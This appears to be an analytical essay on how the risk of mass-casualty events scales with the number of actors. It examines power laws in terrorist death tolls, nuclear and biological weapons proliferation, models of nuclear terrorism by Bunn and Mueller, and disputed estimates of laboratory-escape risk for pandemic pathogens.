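A few terrorist attacks cause a large share of the deaths, so the risk depends on more than how often attacks happen. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analyzed terrorist attacks of all kinds since 1968. The 9,101 attacks that killed at least one person killed an average of 4.35 people each, but the attack on New York on September 11, 2001 killed 2,749.

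They found that the death tolls of the larger attacks follow a power law. The chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to

x^(−(α − 1))

where the exponent α sets how quickly larger attacks become rarer. For attacks with at least 12 deaths, the fitted α was 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06. With α at 2.4, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are 25 times rarer again. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed because extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, one of them would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

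Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested whether the September 11 attack on New York was an outlier. They removed it from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, fitted curves to thousands of random resamples of the rest, and calculated the probability that each curve would produce at least one attack that large. A power law with an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.1 gave about 30%. Other plausible assumptions gave between 11% and 35%, so an attack of that size was not especially surprising.

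If the distribution of death tolls stays the same, doubling the number of attacks doubles the expected number of extreme ones. Under the 30% estimate, about one deadly attack in 37,000 is as large as the one in New York, so the expected number is 0.36 for 13,274 attacks and 0.72 for twice as many. The chance of at least one rises from 30% to 51%. Clauset and Woodard's power-law forecast for 2012 to 2021 gave a 12% chance of at least one such attack with 400 deadly attacks a year, 46% with 2,000 and 94% with 10,000.

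Some evidence suggests that severe attacks increase in proportion to the total. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%. Clauset and colleagues had earlier reported that smaller attacks had become more frequent but major ones had not, but their definition of "major" changed from period to period, and the number of deaths required had risen. Clauset and Woodard's results are easier to interpret because they use a fixed threshold of ten deaths, and they support the proportional model for conventional terrorism.

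A change in the exponent can matter far more than a change in the number of attacks. The table shows how many attacks with at least ten deaths it takes, on average, to produce one of a given size:

| Deaths | α = 2.4 | α = 2.0 | Increase in frequency if α falls to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 10 | 2.5-fold |
| At least 1,000 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 100 | 6-fold |
| At least 10,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 16-fold |
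| At least 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100-fold |

When α is 2 or less, the formula gives no finite average for the number of deaths. In practice, the average then depends mostly on the largest attack that is physically possible. A technology that lets existing attackers kill more people per attack could therefore greatly increase expected harm even if the number of attackers, N, stayed the same.

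Some types of attack already seem to have exponents in this range. Clauset and Woodard estimate 1.93 for international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries. For chemical and biological attacks, Clauset and colleagues estimate 1.5, counting injuries as well as deaths. That estimate is based on only 19 events, and their data overstated the casualties from the largest, the Tokyo subway attack.

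The last two rows of the table are extrapolations, since no attack in the data killed as many as 3,000 people. The 2007 paper rejected an alternative curve, the log-normal, but Clauset and Woodard could not distinguish it from a power law with their data. For an attack the size of the one in New York, the log-normal gives a probability of 11%, compared with 30% for the power law, and the gap widens for larger attacks. The curve also mostly describes attacks with bombs and guns, whose effects stop spreading once the attack is over. Attacks with a contagious disease would probably follow a different distribution, and the record contains too few cases to estimate it.

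### Why there have been so few

After the Tokyo subway attack, many experts expected much worse. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes predictions by senior public figures and political scientists that terrorists would carry out a mass-casualty CBRN attack within five or ten years. Carus wrote in 2001 that it seemed increasingly likely that some group would become able to cause massive casualties with biological agents. No biological attack on that scale has followed. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone.

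Lack of skill explains a good deal of this. Aum had the will and the money but could not make a working biological weapon. Carus describes another group, R.I.S.E., whose founders wanted to kill most people so that humanity could start again. They are about as close to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual as real people come. Binder's data also suggest that plotters often give up because of difficulty rather than a change of heart. Of 32 CBRN plots known to have been abandoned, at least 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons.

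But lack of skill can't explain why the thousands of skilled people almost never attack. They more likely lack the desire, and fear of getting caught may also deter them. The desire is also rare among terrorists. Carus confirmed only 27 terrorist cases in a century, nearly half of them threats or hoaxes, and most groups' aims did not require mass killing.

Policing stops some plots. More than half of POICN's events never became attacks, although Binder's totals don't separate those the police stopped from those the plotters dropped. When Japanese police arrested three Aum leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police didn't know existed. Yet enforcement against Aum was generally lax. Police took samples after neighbors complained about one of the cult's biological releases, but nobody tested the samples until after the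 subway attack. Aum's biological weapons failed even though the authorities did very little to stop them.

Underreporting is harder to assess. Binder's database relies on public sources, and he attributes its large number of American perpetrators mainly to the openness of US courts. Biological attacks are especially easy to miss. Carus notes that nearly all bioterrorists tried to hide their use of an agent, often because their plan depended on the outbreak looking natural. A failed release may also leave no victims. An attack that killed thousands would be much harder to miss.

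If many failed attempts have gone unnoticed, people try more often and succeed less often than the record suggests. The past rate of catastrophes would be the same, but better tools would be more dangerous than the record implies. One attempt a year with a 1% chance of success and one attempt a decade with a 10% chance both produce, on average, one success a century. If a new tool raised the chance of success to 50%, yearly attempts would produce a success every two years, and attempts once a decade would produce one every twenty.

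## The spread of nuclear and biological weapons

So few terrorist groups have tried to use unconventional weapons that their record can't settle how risk grows with the number of capable actors, but governments have a longer record. Since the 1940s, dozens of states could have built nuclear weapons, some tried, and a few succeeded. Their history helps show how fast a catastrophic capability spreads when it is hard to acquire, and whether its owners restrain each other.

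### Who explored, who tried and who succeeded

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 states that at least explored a nuclear weapons program. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Nine of the ten are nuclear-armed in 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa, the tenth, dismantled its arsenal at the end of apartheid. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

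Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, date a program from the year a country's top leader authorized it, if that year is known. The table pairs their starting dates with the year of the first nuclear test or, for Israel, India, South Africa and Pakistan, the year when, in their judgment, the state had a usable weapon.

| State | Program began | First weapon | Years |
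|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1941 | 1952 | 11 |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1943 | 1949 | 6 |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 6 |
| Israel | 1955 | 1966 | 11 |
| China | 1956 | 1964 | 8 |
| India | 1964 | 1988 | 24 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1987 | 15 |
| North Korea | 1982 | 2006 | 24 |

Later nuclear programs mostly took longer, even though the technology was older and better known. The first six states took 7.5 years on average to get nuclear weapons, and the three that started after 1970 took almost 16. India took 24 years, partly because its government held back. It cancelled the program in 1966, revived it in 1972 and tested a device in 1974, but didn't have weapons ready for quick assembly until 1988.

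Forecasters expected nuclear weapons to spread much faster than they did. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, the political scientist John Mueller collects some of their predictions, including John F. Kennedy's remark that "ten, fifteen, twenty" countries might have a nuclear capacity by 1964. There were five at the end of that year. As president in 1963, Kennedy feared ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970, and six or seven in 1975, depending on whether India's test counts.

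Kennedy's 1963 warning described what would happen if arms control failed. Governments then negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, so the warning may have helped to prevent what it predicted. The treaty can't explain all of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, because France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out at first. An essay on the history site Bunk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence.

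Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, predicted the pace of proliferation more accurately than most. He counted seven members of the nuclear club after 35 years and expected the pace to stay slow. In the 45 years since, the total has risen by two.

### Why so many programs stalled

Most states that could have built nuclear weapons never seriously tried. Mueller argues that this is mainly because leaders came to see them as costly, dangerous and likely to antagonize neighboring countries. Outside pressure and protection also stopped some programs. According to Jo and Gartzke, South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 after the United States guaranteed its protection, and Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing facilities in 1976 under foreign pressure.

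Some governments have wanted nuclear weapons but couldn't manage the work of building them. Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), argues that a nuclear program depends on scientists who can work professionally for many years. He argues that leaders who rule through personal loyalty tend to interfere, set unrealistic deadlines and replace experts with favorites, which slows the work more than a lack of equipment does. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) compares the failed programs in Iraq and Libya. Saddam Hussein's regime had capable scientists but couldn't supervise them well, and the program drifted. Libya's state was so weak that it struggled to use the technology it bought abroad.

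This resembles Aum Shinrikyo's experience, in which money and determination didn't make up for poor management. It also suggests that counts of capable actors are often too high, because a state can have the engineers, factories and money and still be unable to combine them. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that a state's chance of success also depends on whether it sprints openly for the bomb, hides its program or merely keeps the option open.

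States also pay attention to whether other states seek nuclear weapons. Kaplow (2022) analyzed nuclear programs from 1968 to 2010 and found that members of the nonproliferation regime were more likely to pursue weapons when others had recently committed more violations. In a proportional model, each actor's decision is independent of the rest. If Kaplow is right, nuclear weapons could spread faster after a few defections, and their spread has stayed slow partly because it was slow before.

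### How uncertain the counts are

Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan, in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009), warned that statistical studies of nuclear proliferation rest on disputed codings and a small number of cases. Lists of states with weapons programs show both problems. Jo and Gartzke identify 21 states and Bleek identifies 17, though a second published summary of Bleek's paper gives 16. The share of programs that produced a weapon ranges from 48% to 63%, depending on the list.

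Disagreements about individual states are larger. Mueller writes that Canada, Italy and Norway could have built the bomb but never even considered it. Ariel Levite's list, which Jo and Gartzke summarize, includes all three among the countries that tried and gave up. Jo and Gartzke have no entry for Libya. Their entry for Yugoslavia dates the start of the program to 1948 in its heading and 1953 in its text.

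*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) separates three stages on the path to a nuclear weapon: exploring, pursuing and acquiring. This is more informative than a simple yes or no, but it spreads the same few states over more categories. When PNNL, a US government laboratory, tested a forecasting model against those categories, it had to use past years as well, because so few states are at any stage at one time.

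With so few cases, a reasonable change in method can overturn a result. Matthew Kroenig found that states that receive sensitive nuclear help are more likely to acquire weapons. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler report in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation* that this finding disappears when the analysis includes broader measures of state capacity. The evidence that the number of nuclear-armed states has grown slowly is strong, because a nuclear arsenal is hard to hide for decades. Explanations that depend on which states tried to acquire weapons, and when, are much less certain.

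### Whether more nuclear states mean more risk

A war needs at least two sides, which gives one simple reason to expect risk to grow faster than the number of armed states. Each of n states can be paired with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

Two nuclear states form one pair, nine form 36, and 20 would form 190. If every pair had the same chance of war, going from nine states to 20 would multiply the risk by more than five. But some pairs, such as Britain and France, are unlikely to fight. If each new nuclear state adds one serious rivalry, the number of dangerous pairs grows only in proportion to the number of nuclear states.

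The historical record does not establish whether risk follows the number of nuclear states or the number of pairs of them. By the dates in the table, the ten states have accumulated about 530 state-years and 1,700 pair-years since August 1945 without using a nuclear weapon in war. As with terrorist attempts, dividing three by each total gives the 95% upper bound on the rate. With today's nine states, the two bounds are close, at one nuclear war every 20 years if risk follows the number of states and one every 16 years if it follows the number of pairs. With 20 states, in a world like the one Kennedy feared, the bounds differ threefold, at one war every nine years and one every three years.

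Both calculations assume that a state's behavior doesn't change when others arm. *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (Intriligator and Brito, 1981) separates deliberate war from accidental war because the two risks can move in opposite directions. When more states are armed, a government considering an attack has to fear retaliation from more of them, so the chance of deliberate war can fall. But every additional arsenal adds a chance of accidental war.

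Suppose that the yearly chance of deliberate war, for all states together, halves each time the number of nuclear states doubles, while each arsenal adds a 0.05% chance of accidental war:

| Nuclear states | Deliberate war | Accidental war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1.0% | 1.25% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that total risk can fall and then rise again as weapons spread. Even if past proliferation was safe, further proliferation may not be, because risk could already be near its lowest point.

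Brito and Intriligator later pointed out in *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (1996) that the overall risk of war depends on how much more cautious each state becomes, not just whether it does. If nine states each have the same small chance of starting a war and a tenth joins them, the total risk falls only if the chance per state drops by more than 10%. If the drop is smaller, the total risk rises even though each state is more cautious.

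Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, made a stronger case for deterrence. They argued that a conflict is most likely to become nuclear when only one side has the weapons, as in 1945, and that the chance falls to zero once all states have them. If k states out of n are armed, there are k(n − k) pairs with one armed side. For 20 states:

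| Armed states | Pairs with one side armed | Pairs with both sides armed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 5 | 75 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 45 |
| 15 | 75 | 105 |
| 20 | 0 | 190 |

On this view, the danger peaks when half of the states are armed. A world with 20 armed states is safer than a world with one only if deterrence is reliable enough to make nuclear war less than a tenth as likely between two armed states as between an armed and an unarmed state. Even then, the world would first have to pass through the dangerous period when about half of the states are armed.

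Waltz reached a similar conclusion without a formal model. He argued that nuclear weapons make it so obvious how destructive war would be that even a reckless government becomes careful, since a small chance of losing a few cities outweighs almost anything it could gain. A gradual spread would therefore make war rarer. Sagan replied in their book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995), that nuclear weapons are directly controlled by military organizations, which have routines, blind spots and interests of their own. Without assuming that new nuclear states have irrational leaders, he argued that officers may favor attacking a rival before its arsenal is ready, may fail to protect their own weapons from a first strike, and may hide safety problems.

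*Conflicts that leave something to chance* (2025) formally models a danger between deliberate war and pure accident. Two states dispute something that neither values enough to launch a nuclear first strike. They may still fight over it with conventional forces, and that fighting carries some risk of becoming nuclear. Deterrence works in Waltz's sense, because no leader chooses nuclear war, but every crisis still adds to the risk of one.

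In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller tested the claims about deterrence against records of conflicts. Earlier statistical work had implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other than other pairs of states. Such an extreme estimate is suspect because it can arise when the data contain no wars between nuclear states, which leaves the size of the estimated effect without a limit. Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and were neither more nor less prone to smaller clashes. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war. They think this is because states expand their interests after they acquire the weapons.

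Their result is strong evidence against the 2.7 million figure but only weak evidence against deterrence. If ordinary pairs of states fought once every 2,000 pair-years, 1,700 pair-years would produce less than one war on average. India and Pakistan did fight a limited war in 1999. A sample of that size is too small to reveal a moderate calming effect. A single nuclear war could also kill more people than many conventional wars, so a count of wars can't show whether the expected harm has fallen.

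### Actors that deterrence does not reach

A threat of retaliation works when the attacker expects the victim to identify and punish him, and when he cares about the punishment. In symbols, it deters if

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from the attack

If a government would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as it could gain from an attack, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. Governments have cities, armies and territory to lose, and a missile can be traced to its launch site. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous sees almost no chance of retaliation, and one who intends to die may consider it almost no loss. In either case, the expected loss from retaliation can be smaller than the gain from attacking, even if the victim could destroy any country on earth.

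The arguments of Waltz and of Bueno de Mesquita and Riker don't apply to the apocalyptic residual. They depend on armed actors restraining each other, which may lower the average attempt rate as more states arm. A thousand anonymous attackers don't restrain each other, so there is no similar reason for the rate to fall as more individuals become capable.

Terrorist organizations fall somewhere in between. Most have leaders who want to survive and supporters they could alienate. They can also lose interest in a weapon that seems unlikely to work. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) expects better security to reduce the number of attempts as well as how often they succeed, because groups tend to act when they see a good chance of success. He thinks governments are very unlikely to give such a group a bomb, since investigators might trace it back to them and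 the retaliation would be overwhelming.

### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

Earlier models assumed that the risk of nuclear theft was proportional to the number of sites with bomb material, or to the quantity of material. Bunn starts with the number of groups that want a bomb and have some chance of getting one. In this model, a site with enough material for a thousand bombs adds little more risk than one with enough for ten. The number of sites still matters, because having more of them makes it more likely that one is badly guarded.

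His example has two groups, each with a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or the material for one. That gives 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt takes one of four routes:

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
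| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20% chance that an attempt yields the material or a weapon. Bunn then assumes a 40% chance that the group ends up with a working bomb and a 70% chance that it delivers and detonates it. Multiplying the three gives a 5.6% chance that an attempt ends in an attack. The chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, and over ten years it is 29%. If an attack causes $4 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $1.17 trillion per decade.

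The ten-year probability would be 16% with one such group, 50% with four and 82% with ten. Risk is nearly proportional to the number of groups at first and then levels off, as in the at-least-one formula. These calculations assume that every group is equally capable. Bunn notes that adding minor groups would raise the total much less, because their chance of success is very small.

The number of groups is the best-supported input. The Belfer Center's *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism* names al-Qaeda, groups in the North Caucasus and Aum Shinrikyo as the only terrorists known to have systematically sought nuclear weapons. The attempt rate has weaker support. Bunn counts three to six known attempts in 15 years, or 10% to 20% per year for each of two groups. He uses 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Using only the known attempts would lower the ten-year probability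 to between 11% and 21%.

The success rates are mostly based on judgment. Bunn's 20% chance of acquisition is compatible with the record, since six attempts at that rate would all fail about a quarter of the time, but a chance of 2% or nearly zero is also compatible. He presents the example as one plausible set of values and invites readers to substitute their own.

Bunn also uses the model to compare policies. He calculates that a counterterrorism effort that removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the success rate of the others by 40% would reduce the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%. But he mistakenly starts from the yearly probability of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance per attempt. With the right number, the risk falls to about 15%, which is half the original risk rather than a third. His estimate that better security at nuclear sites would reduce the risk from 29% to 14% is correct.

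*The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it* (Bunn, 2020), a set of lecture slides, presents the same model with pessimistic and optimistic inputs. The pessimistic inputs give a probability of 27% over ten years, and the optimistic inputs give 0.78%. This 35-fold gap arises because moderate differences in several inputs multiply together. The pessimistic version has six times as many attempts, about twice the chance of acquiring material, and 3.5 times the chance of turning it into an explosion.

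### Mueller's twenty obstacles

Mueller divides the same plot into many more steps. The group has to find corrupt insiders who won't betray it, get the material out of the country while the authorities search for it, recruit skilled people whose absence nobody notices, build a bomb in secret, and move it to the target with the help of other reliable people. He counts 20 obstacles in all. If a group has an even chance of clearing each one, it clears them all about once in a million attempts. If the chance is one in three, the odds of clearing them all are one in 3.5 billion.

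Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report that expert estimates of the annual probability of nuclear terrorism differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. They compare Mueller's lowest figure with a forecast by the political scientist Graham Allison, who wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. Allison's forecast covers ten years, while Mueller's figure covers one attempt. When both are converted to a ten-year basis, using Bunn's figure of six attempts per decade, they still differ by a factor of almost 300 million.

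Bunn and Mueller disagree about how likely a group is to clear each obstacle, not about how many obstacles there are. Bunn's 5.6% per attempt is what 20 obstacles would give if a group cleared each of them 87% of the time. The dispute is whether a serious group would usually complete a typical step or would have only about an even chance. Michael Levi, who also stressed how much could go wrong for the plotters, gave an example that was optimistic from a terrorist's point of view, in which ten steps with an 80% chance each give an 11% chance of overall success.

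More attempts can't close the gap. A thousand independent attempts at one in a million still have only a 0.1% chance of producing a success. It makes a much larger difference if a group can fail at one step and try that step again, or if the steps depend on the same underlying competence. The table starts from Mueller's 20 steps at 50%:

| Assumption | Chance that one plot succeeds |
|---|---|
| One try at each step, all independent | 1 in a million |
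| Two tries at each step | 0.3% |
| Three tries at each step | 7% |
| Three tries, but each failure has a 20% chance of ending the plot | 0.7% |
| One try; a tenth of groups clear 90% of steps and the rest about 46% | 1.2% |

Allowing three tries per step raises Mueller's estimate to slightly above Bunn's. In the last row, the average group still has a 50% chance at each step, but the overall chance of success is more than 10,000 times as high as in the first row. Nearly all of that chance comes from the competent tenth of groups. Anyone who multiplies the averages is implicitly assuming that a group that has cleared 15 obstacles is no more likely to clear the next one than a group that has just started.

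Dependence between steps can also help the defenders. If guards notice a theft, a worldwide search begins, which makes every later step harder. Mueller makes this point about armed theft, and Bunn suggests it as one reason terrorists have not openly attacked a site to steal material. A failed purchase can also lead the police to the buyer. A group can therefore retry work it does in private with less risk than work that requires dealing with strangers.

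Mueller's strongest evidence about those dealings is that none of the known thieves of highly enriched uranium had a connection to al-Qaeda or a buyer lined up, and most were caught while looking for a buyer. Bunn accepts that bringing buyer and seller together is a major barrier, but warns that thieves with reliable buyers may be the ones who escape notice.

No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon in the 20 years since Bunn published his model. The chance of this was about 50% with his inputs and almost 100% with Mueller's. It should therefore about double the odds that an open-minded observer gives Mueller's estimate over Bunn's, which is a small shift when the estimates differ by a factor of tens of thousands. The period also included large investments in security. According to Bunn's slides, more than half of the countries that once had weapons-usable material have got rid of it.

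Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", for which nobody has enough data to give a meaningful probability. They object in particular that models estimating this probability treat terrorists' choices as fixed inputs, although terrorists adapt. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations instead. This is a good reason to distrust the 29% as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to using the model to find out what people disagree about, which Downes and Hobbs themselves recommend.

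### State biological weapons programs

About as many states seem to have tried to build biological weapons as nuclear ones, even though biological weapons require far less industry. Documents and official admissions establish about a dozen state biological weapons programs since the First World War, including those of Germany, France, Japan, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. Lists that include suspected programs contain more than 20.

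Very few of these states used the weapons in war. German agents infected animals bound for the Allied armies in the First World War. Japan attacked Chinese towns before and during the Second World War, and estimates of the deaths range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. South Africa's program in the 1980s was partly for assassinating opponents. Two wartime users would be 17% of 12 programs but 8% of 24, so uncertainty about the number of programs is enough to change the rate by half. Covert use mistaken for a natural outbreak would change it further.

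Intelligence agencies have missed biological weapons programs and reported ones that did not exist. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program until tens of thousands of people worked in it. Western governments grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Iraq hid an offensive program from UN inspectors until 1995. In 2002, American intelligence concluded that Iraq had an active program again, but inspectors found none after the 2003 invasion. The US government now believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs, which both countries deny.

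A nuclear program needs large plants and special materials that satellites and inspectors can look for. A biological weapons program can occupy part of an ordinary research institute or vaccine factory, and much of its work looks the same as legitimate medical work. The count of nuclear-armed states is therefore nearly exact, but the count of states with biological weapons could be wrong by a factor of two.

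States had reasons for restraint that didn't depend on how easy biological weapons were to make. An epidemic can spread back to the country that started it, and a government with nuclear weapons has little need for a second, less predictable deterrent. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, would lose if poorer states learned to make a cheap substitute. The main danger in this argument is the number of capable actors, and the argument persuaded the government to give up its own capability to keep that number low.

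## Accidents as the number of laboratories grows

Laboratory accidents are the cleanest test of the proportional model. Unlike deliberate misuse, they need no motive, so researchers don't have to guess what share of laboratories is willing to cause harm. Researchers can count exposure in laboratory-years, meaning one laboratory operating for one year. If laboratories are alike and their accidents are independent, twice as many laboratories should have twice as many accidents.

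Most of the debate concerns high-containment laboratories, those at the top two of four biosafety levels. Level 3 laboratories have filtered air and restricted access, and handle pathogens that can cause serious disease when inhaled. Level 4 laboratories handle the most dangerous pathogens, especially those with no vaccine or treatment, and workers there often wear sealed suits.

### Estimates from past infections

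The usual calculation has the same form as the four-factor formula:

expected deaths per year = laboratories × accidental infections per laboratory-year × chance that an infection spreads widely × deaths if it does

The biochemist Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester published an early estimate of the risk of a laboratory escape in 2012. As they restated it in HuffPost's *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, 42 laboratories studying potential pandemic pathogens had an 80% chance of at least one escape within 12.8 years, which works out at about 0.3% per laboratory per year. Klotz now describes his 2012 results as out of date, according to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*.

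*The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) uses US government records for 2004 to 2010, which show four infections in level 3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one escape, defined here as an infected worker going home without anyone noticing the infection. Klotz and Sylvester estimate a 1% to 30% chance that such a worker starts a pandemic.

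They also gave a worst-case estimate of a 27% chance of a pandemic from the same ten laboratories. It relies on a rate of 2.4% a year from a government assessment of a planned laboratory in Kansas. That rate is a shaky substitute because the assessment was about foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock. The government later cut its 50-year estimate from over 70% to 0.11%, though a National Research Council committee found the new figure far too optimistic.

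Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, combined the same 0.2% with a 5% to 60% chance of global spread. Each year of a laboratory's work on a virulent, contagious influenza virus would carry a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. They assumed a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, which gives 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper reports 2 million to 1.4 billion, which doesn't follow from its inputs. Its expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. This range is wide mainly because the assumed fatality rate varies 60-fold and the chance of spread twelvefold.

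### Fouchier's reply

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory in Rotterdam had altered an avian influenza virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied to Lipsitch and Inglesby in January 2015 that historical averages ignore the safeguards in laboratories like his. He started from the same US records, which included no viral infections in 70,000 person-years, and reduced the rate step by step:

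| Safeguard | Assumed reduction | Infections per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | under 1 in 70,000 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10-fold | under 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination against the strain | 65% | under 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 80% | under 1 in 10 million |

He then divided the chance of onward spread by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers should shed less virus, by 100 again for quarantine, and by two because the altered viruses spread less well than pandemic influenza. This lowered the chance from 60% to 0.003%. For the ten people with access to his laboratory, he expected an infection that spreads to others less than once every 33 billion years.

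Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, argued that Fouchier should have used the 3/T bound for a record of no infections, which is three times his figure. Fouchier had also excluded bacterial infections but included bacteriology laboratories in the 70,000 person-years. They called the tenfold reduction arbitrary and argued that drugs and vaccination together would cut infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. Some of the workers in the US records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing the risk further for those benefits counts them twice.

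One mistake can defeat several safeguards. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. Precautions in the original laboratory can't protect people who receive such a sample.

Fouchier's multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, as in Lohn's model of layered defenses. But drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, so both fail if nobody does. Klotz and Sylvester quote a simulation study that put the chance of an escape going undetected at 5% to 15%. If a tenth of infections go unnoticed, and workers with unnoticed infections spread the virus at half the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, the overall chance of spread is 0.25% to 3%, about a thousand times Fouchier's figure. Vaccination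 might reduce that chance somewhat.

The two sides were also estimating different things. Fouchier's figure is for one unusually careful laboratory, whereas the proportional model requires an average over all laboratories. If nine laboratories in ten were as safe as he believes his is and the tenth had the 0.2% infection rate, the average would be 0.02%, and the tenth laboratory would account for nearly all the expected infections.

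Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, applied Fouchier's own infection rate to 30 laboratories over ten years and found a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. Assuming a 10% chance that an infection would cause a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did, he calculated 4,200 expected deaths. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, objected that just over a handful of laboratories did this work and that Klotz had ignored his much lower estimate of onward spread. Replacing the 10% with one in 100,000 reduces the expected deaths to less than one. Fouchier conceded that the tenfold reduction needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some strains, and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from removing a virus on purpose.

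### The Gryphon assessment

The US government paused funding for such experiments in 2014 and commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess them. In a presentation to a government advisory board, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) described the purpose of this mainly comparative assessment as finding how much riskier work on altered viruses is than work on natural ones.

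According to Undark, Gryphon estimated that US influenza and coronavirus laboratories would have one accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years, and that about one infection in 250 would lead to a pandemic. Together, these estimates imply a pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years.

Gryphon Scientific's estimate of the infection rate was close to a guess. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, quotes a draft in which Gryphon knew of no infections at about 100 laboratories over 20 years but assumed that three had gone unreported. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is also the 95% upper bound when none are observed, but that bound holds only if the laboratories would have detected and reported every infection. Most of them worked on seasonal influenza, and Klotz points out that a worker who catches it will probably assume it came from outside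 the laboratory.

Klotz also thought the one-in-250 figure might be 50 times too low. Gryphon had multiplied a 2% chance that an infection causes a local outbreak by a 20% chance that the outbreak becomes a pandemic. Klotz argued that one infected researcher could start a pandemic directly. But every pandemic begins as a local outbreak, so the disagreement is over how often one infected person starts a local outbreak. Gryphon's 2% was for seasonal influenza, to which many people are partly immune, so it could easily be too low for a new strain.

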